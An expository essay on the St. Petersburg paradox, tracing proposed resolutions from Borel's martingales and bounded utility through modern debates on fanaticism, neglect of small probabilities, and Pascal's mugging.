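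A limited bank therefore makes the St. Petersburg game look reasonable partly because the prizes double so quickly that any real fortune cuts off the series after a few dozen terms. When the payments build up gradually, the bank's limit still makes the price finite but can leave it far above what a sensible person would pay. Whatever Bertrand thought about solvency, this example shows that the bank's limit cannot explain in general why people refuse bets with a high mathematical expectation.

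### Borel's betting systems

Émile Borel (1871–1956), a leading French probabilist and Bertrand's nephew by marriage, found the same difficulty in martingales, betting systems that gamblers hope will turn a fair game into a sure profit. In his lectures of 1908–1909, he described a player who stakes one franc on each toss and stops as soon as he is a franc ahead. The player is certain to succeed if he can keep playing, for the same reason that a player with a single franc is certain to lose it, but his average wait is also infinite. In theory, both he and his opponent could become as rich as they liked by repeating the system.

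Borel took up the St. Petersburg game only in 1939. On the practical question, he accepted the finite-bank answer. In a 1950 book quoted by Bru and colleagues, he wrote that only the first terms of the series are "effectively negotiable", since the later ones represent sums too large for anyone to pay. He had no interest in moral expectation, which he described as "abandoned". He added a way to win the St. Petersburg prizes through a series of ordinary fair bets.

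In Borel's system, Peter bets against Paul at even odds and stops the first time he wins. On toss n he stakes (n + 1) · 2ⁿ⁻¹ francs.

| Toss | Peter's stake in francs | Overall gain if he wins this toss | Overall loss if he loses this toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 5,632 | 1,024 | 10,240 |

If Peter first wins on toss n, he recovers his earlier losses and is 2ⁿ francs ahead. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so he receives the St. Petersburg prizes with the same probabilities. Yet he pays Paul nothing to enter, and Paul cannot complain, because every toss is fair. If the classical rule is right, the bank should not sell the chance at these prizes at any finite price, yet Peter can get it for nothing. Borel thought this more paradoxical than the original problem.

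The explanation depends on whether Peter can be forced to stop before he wins. Suppose the players agree on a limit of n tosses. Each possible win contributes one franc to Peter's expectation, for a total of n. But he has one chance in 2ⁿ of losing every toss, which would leave him down n · 2ⁿ francs. This possibility subtracts n francs, so his expectation is zero for any limit fixed in advance. It becomes infinite only if there is no limit, even though he needs two tosses on average to win. Borel concluded that a game made up of fair rounds must be fair if the number of rounds is bounded, but need not be otherwise. In notes published in 1949 and 1950, he gave the calculation for any fixed limit. Bru and colleagues regard this as an original mathematical solution of the paradox, which anticipated a basic result of modern martingale theory.

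Borel's solution explains where the infinite expectation comes from but does not determine what a player should pay. It also shows the risk that the original contract places on the bank. With a million francs, Peter can cover 15 successive losses but not a sixteenth. In 32,767 cases out of 32,768 he wins between 2 and 32,768 francs, and in the remaining case he loses 491,520. His expectation is zero, but a man of ordinary prudence might well decline to play. Paul's fortune also limits the game, since he must match each of Peter's stakes. In a text published posthumously in 1958, Borel remarked that the players' combined fortune may be unknown but must be finite.

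## Bounded utility, negligible probabilities and fanaticism

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm gives the St. Petersburg game a modest value even if the bank can pay any sum, but only because the prizes do no more than double. In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger objected that larger prizes bring the paradox back. According to the encyclopedia article *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, decision theorists now agree that he was right. Suppose that the bank pays e^(2ⁿ) francs when heads first comes up on toss n, where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. The logarithm of the prize is then 2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds

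(1/2ⁿ) · ln(e^(2ⁿ)) = (1/2ⁿ) · 2ⁿ = 1

to the moral expectation, which is infinite again.

The first three prizes are about 7, 55 and 2,981 francs, the fourth is nearly 9 million, and the fifth is about 79 trillion. A bank with a million francs could not pay the fourth in full, and that limit would reduce the game's value to about 113 francs for a player who owns nothing else. Menger's objection therefore matters only if we ignore the bank's solvency and ask whether the logarithm is the right measure of value.

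Other curves have the same weakness. Under Gabriel Cramer's square root, prizes of 4ⁿ francs still give the game an infinite expected value, and if a measure of value has no upper limit, the bank can choose an nth prize worth at least 2ⁿ units. Modern versions of the paradox state the prizes in units of utility instead of money. The economist Robert Aumann suggested that such prizes might be religious or aesthetic experiences, or research with spectacular results.

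### A ceiling on value

One way to block every game of this kind is to adopt a bounded utility, a measure of value with a fixed upper limit. Cramer's first proposal, in 1728, did this by supposing that any sum above 2²⁴ coins, or 16,777,216, was worth no more to him than 2²⁴. His first prize is one coin, so each of the first 24 prizes adds half a coin to the expectation. The later prizes all count as 2²⁴ coins and together add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The game is therefore worth 12 + 1 = 13 coins.

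A bank that owned exactly 2²⁴ coins would give the same result as Cramer's ceiling on value. Cramer moved from one idea to the other in his letter, published in Bernoulli's correspondence, where he says that larger sums are worth the same to him and then adds "or rather that I am never able to receive more". But the two claims are different. An honest bank with unlimited funds removes the limit on payment, so the finite-bank answer no longer applies. The ceiling on value remains, because a player who feels as Cramer did would gain no more from 2¹⁰⁰ coins than from 2²⁴.

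Cramer admitted that his assumption was not quite right, since 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million. However, a bounded measure can keep rising. For example, suppose that x coins are worth

1,000 · x/(x + 1,000,000)

units. Ten million coins are then worth about 909 units and 100 million about 990, and no sum is ever worth 1,000.

The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended a bounded utility because it avoids the paradox. Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility, offers some further support. It requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is worth 1 unit, B is worth 2 units, and C is a St. Petersburg game of infinite value. Any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble better than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is worse than B. A bound restores continuity by ruling out infinitely valuable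 games. But someone who thinks such games are possible can reject the axiom instead, so this argument will mostly persuade people who are already suspicious of such games.

Bounding utility also has a drawback. If value cannot exceed 1,000 units, a 0.001 chance of any prize is worth at most 1 unit, which is always less than a sure 10. This seems sensible when the prize is money, but it is harder to accept when the prize is saving lives, because the chance is still worth less than the sure 10 units whether it would save a billion lives or a billion billion.

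Bounded utility can also have strange implications when the probabilities are ordinary. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first bet is better.

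### Small trades that lead to fanaticism

If utility is unbounded, expected utility theory leads to fanaticism, which means that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is a prize large enough that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call this "recklessness" and show that it does not depend on expected utility or on multiplying values by probabilities.

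In their example, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night.

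The general argument runs as follows.

1. A large enough increase in a prize always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. A finite series of slight decreases can bring a probability from certainty down to any level above zero.
4. Therefore, for any sure good, some prize is so large that a tiny chance of it is better.

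The third step is arithmetic. If each trade lowers the probability by 0.1 percent, for example, 13,809 trades bring it below one in a million. So anyone who rejects fanaticism must either refuse at least one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or give up the second premise, transitivity. They mostly don't question transitivity and instead compare the drawbacks of fanaticism and timidity.

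Bounded utility is a form of timidity that stops the trading at a definite point. Suppose the limit is 1,000 units and the man's ticket gives him a prize worth v with probability p. The next ticket can be worth at most 1,000 · 0.999p = 999p. Once v reaches 999, he should refuse every further trade on these terms, however much the devil adds to the prize. The rule is clear, but it rejects the first premise where the prizes are largest, and many people will find the premise just as convincing there.

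Timidity can also make a choice depend on distant events that the choice does not affect. Suppose we can create either a huge number of happy lives with probability p, or far fewer with a much smaller probability q. The first option is obviously better. Now suppose that, whatever we do, the smaller number of happy lives will also arise in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where our first option would succeed. Counting both galaxies, the second option gives the smaller number with probability p + q, while the first gives a vastly larger number with probability p. This is now one of the devil's trades, and for some numbers a timid view implies that the first option is no longer better.

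One problem with fanaticism is that it leads to a more general form of the St. Petersburg paradox. A fanatic can always find a prize so large that he prefers a 1/2 chance of it to some starting good, then a second prize so large that he prefers a 1/4 chance of it to the first, and so on. If a game offers all these prizes with these probabilities, he prefers the game to any result it can produce. After playing, he will want to exchange his winnings for a new game, whatever he has won. A player who gives up mathematical expectation therefore still faces the paradox if he accepts every trade of a prize for a smaller chance of a large enough one.

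### Wilkinson's defense and Russell's reply

Some philosophers accept the fanatical conclusion. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful future lives possible. The same problem arises if the number of lives is finite but enormous. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research looks absurd, but gives this intuition little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

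Wilkinson argues that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when all the values in both are multiplied by the same number. The bounded formula given above breaks this rule if x counts lives instead of coins. It ranks a 1/2 chance of saving 300,000 lives above saving 100,000 for certain, by about 115 units to 91. When both numbers of lives are multiplied by 100, the sure option wins by about 909 to 484. Such a reversal is reasonable for money, which people value for what it buys, but Wilkinson sees no reason why each additional life should count for less. A view can avoid the reversal without being fanatical only if it lets arbitrarily small differences in probability outweigh any difference in value.

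Wilkinson's main argument involves the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and judges that a particular long shot is no better than a safe option. If he is uncertain enough about how much good and bad the world already contains, including in the ancient past, the long shot can give a greater chance of reaching any given level of total value, so he should prefer it. Yet he knows that if he studied the Indus Valley and resolved his uncertainty, he would return to his first judgment whatever he found. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to hold a preference while knowing that any possible discovery would remove it.

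Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have such preferences too. A fanatic must accept that some St. Petersburg games are better than any of their own results. Given a choice between two of these games, he prefers the one with slightly larger prizes. But if he learned what that game would pay, he would no longer prefer it, because any particular result is worse than a chance to play the other game. The principle behind Wilkinson's argument therefore counts against fanaticism as well.

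Russell finds a similar problem in the argument about distant galaxies, which relies on the idea that adding the same distant events to two options cannot change which is better. Let game W pay 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ. Games X and Y also depend on one extra coin toss. On heads, X pays 1 life and Y pays one less than twice W's payoff. On tails, the payoffs of X and Y are swapped. The table shows the first few cases.

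| | Heads, W pays 2 | Heads, W pays 4 | Tails, W pays 2 | Tails, W pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

W pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, while X pays 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. If distant events make no difference, W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations pay the same total in every case.

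A weaker principle, restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But this restriction needs a justification, since the reason for ignoring distant events does not depend on how many outcomes a gamble has. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His objections weaken Wilkinson's case but do not make a bound on value any easier to accept.

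More recent work has tried to compare games of infinite value while keeping values unbounded. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that ordinary expectation gives two such games the same infinite value even when one is plainly better, and it distinguishes larger infinite values from smaller ones. This requires either giving up continuity or allowing infinitely small probabilities. The approach helps a player choose between two St. Petersburg games, but a game of infinite value still beats every guaranteed finite good, so the problem of fanaticism remains.

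### Ignoring the smallest chances

Nicolas Bernoulli preferred a third answer, which was to count very small probabilities as zero rather than limit the bank's funds or the value of its prizes. He proposed this in 1714 because he considered such unlikely outcomes "morally impossible", or too improbable to matter in practice. In 1728 he applied the idea to a man who refuses to pay 20 coins for Cramer's game. He argued that such a man treats any chance of 1/32 or less as zero, which makes the game worth 2 coins. When he repeated the argument to Daniel in 1732, he counted the prize with probability exactly 1/32, which made the game worth 2½ coins.

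He knew the cutoff was a weak point. He told Cramer that nobody can say exactly where it lies, and that there is no more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as zero than a chance of 1/99. Cramer answered that his own method was easier to apply, because he could ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him but could never determine when a probability becomes zero.

In 1777, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities of 1/10,000 or less. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the next day, although the odds against it are only 10,189 to 1 according to mortality tables. With prizes of 2ⁿ francs, only the first 13 then count, and the game is worth 13 francs. But although his argument shows that people ignore such risks, it does not show that they are right to do so.

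The result also depends on how we divide the outcomes. Each prize after the thirteenth has a probability below 1/10,000, so Buffon's rule removes it. Together, these prizes have a probability of 1/8,192, which is above his threshold. If the player describes them as a single outcome, "at least 16,384 francs", he has to count it, and it adds at least 2 francs to the price. The rule can also remove every outcome. A shuffled deck of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, each with a probability far below any plausible threshold, yet one of them must occur.

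Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the most extreme results at each end of a gamble, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The repaired rule no longer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. But it is hardly less fanatical, because if the threshold is 0.00001 and values are unbounded, a chance of 0.000011 can still justify giving up any sure good.

In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer (2010) tested whether people neglect small chances by asking subjects what they would pay for shortened versions of the game with different maximum prizes. By mathematical expectation, each additional toss should raise the price by the same amount. In the first of three studies, subjects made the same offers for games of different lengths. The other two studies looked for the point beyond which further tosses made no difference. Offers were the same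 for all versions that allowed more than six tails in a row, from which Neugebauer concludes that subjects ignored probabilities of 1/64 or less. But Neugebauer also reports that offers were the same in all games with probabilities below 1/16 and maximum prizes above 16 euros, which suggests a higher cutoff.

Doubts about payment can hardly explain a cutoff at 16 euros. Neither can logarithmic utility, which is nearly linear when the prizes are small compared with a person's fortune. Neglect of small chances explains the cutoff better, but ignoring chances below 1/16 would be bad advice. Daniel Bernoulli's merchant Caius, who faced a 1/20 chance of losing his cargo, would have had no reason to buy insurance at any price.

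Modern defenders of ignoring small probabilities offer arguments rather than a fixed threshold. Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) argues that no practical rule can demand infinite precision, so a person who may ignore outcomes of probability zero may also ignore those with probabilities sufficiently close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance must apply to the new threshold, and then to the next, until a person may ignore everything. Smith also lets the threshold vary between gambles. In a gamble with finitely many outcomes, it can be lower than the probability of the least likely outcome, so that none are ignored. His approach therefore resolves the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes, but does not prevent fanaticism in finite gambles.

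Bradley Monton (2019) argues that maximizing expected value works well only over a very long series of choices, and nobody lives that long. This is a good reason for a single player to refuse a long shot. Wilkinson answers that moral choices are different, because many people make them and the gains and losses can average out across the group.

Bertrand, too, thought that one could confidently exclude very rare combinations, and he illustrated this with the Pont-Neuf, a bridge in Paris. He is not known to have applied this idea to the St. Petersburg game, and doing so would not have given him a finite equitable price. A player can confidently predict that he will not see twenty tails in a row, but the equitable price must still be calculated using the full probability of that outcome.

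### Pascal's mugging

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a simpler test of these answers, which he called Pascal's mugging. In one version, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow, by magic, with an enormous number of days of happy life. You are nearly certain that he is lying. But if the value of happy days has no limit, he can apparently overcome your doubt by promising more of them.

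Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to you and the stranger promises V happy days in return. If you give his promise probability q, handing over the wallet has an expected return of q · V days. The table compares two ways q might fall as V grows.

| Days promised | Expected return if q = 1/(10V) | Expected return if q = 1/(10√V) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 100,000 |

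In the first case, doubling the promise halves your trust, so the wallet is always worth more than the promise's expected value. In the second, your trust also falls toward zero, but so slowly that the expected value of a large enough promise exceeds the value of the wallet. Doubt gives you reason to refuse every offer only if it grows at least as fast as the promised prize. As with an unlimited bank, any fixed chance that the stranger can deliver whatever he promises is enough to make some offer worth accepting.

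This condition is stricter than in the St. Petersburg game, where the probability halves each time the prize doubles, so a credibility of 1/n² for the nth prize is low enough to keep the price finite. The mugger tosses no coin, so if he promised 2²⁰ days and you gave him the same credibility of 1/20², the expected return would be about 2,621 days.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, also consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg paradox. They propose a "many muggers" response that keeps classical decision theory. Someone replying this way can point out that keeping the wallet also carries some tiny chance of a vast reward, perhaps from another magician who favors the cautious. This helps only if the other chances are at least as good as the mugger's, but his explicit promise might be slight evidence in his favor.

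A bound on value works whatever you believe about the mugger. If no number of happy days can be worth more than 1,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance of receiving them is worth at most 0.001 units.

### Fanaticism and Bertrand's distinction

No modern author in this debate appears to draw on Bertrand, but his distinction between a fair price and advice bears on the expected-value argument for fanaticism. He would accept the calculation that a tiny chance of a huge prize has a higher expectation than a sure good, but not the conclusion that someone should therefore choose the tiny chance.

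This does not answer Beckstead and Thomas. Their argument does not use mathematical expectation, and the dying man has to accept or refuse each ticket whatever its fair price. Bertrand's distinction gives him no reason to stop at one trade rather than another. The modern position closest to Bertrand's may be one that Russell attributes to the philosopher Christian Tarsney, on which a fanatical gamble and a sure good are often incomparable, with neither better than the other. But Tarsney, unlike Bertrand, offers a rule for choosing, which is to reject any option when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

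Bertrand's distinction applies even less to Wilkinson's donor, who is not betting against anyone. The donor only has to decide which of two charities should get his $2,000, and Bertrand said that the mathematician does not ask that kind of question.
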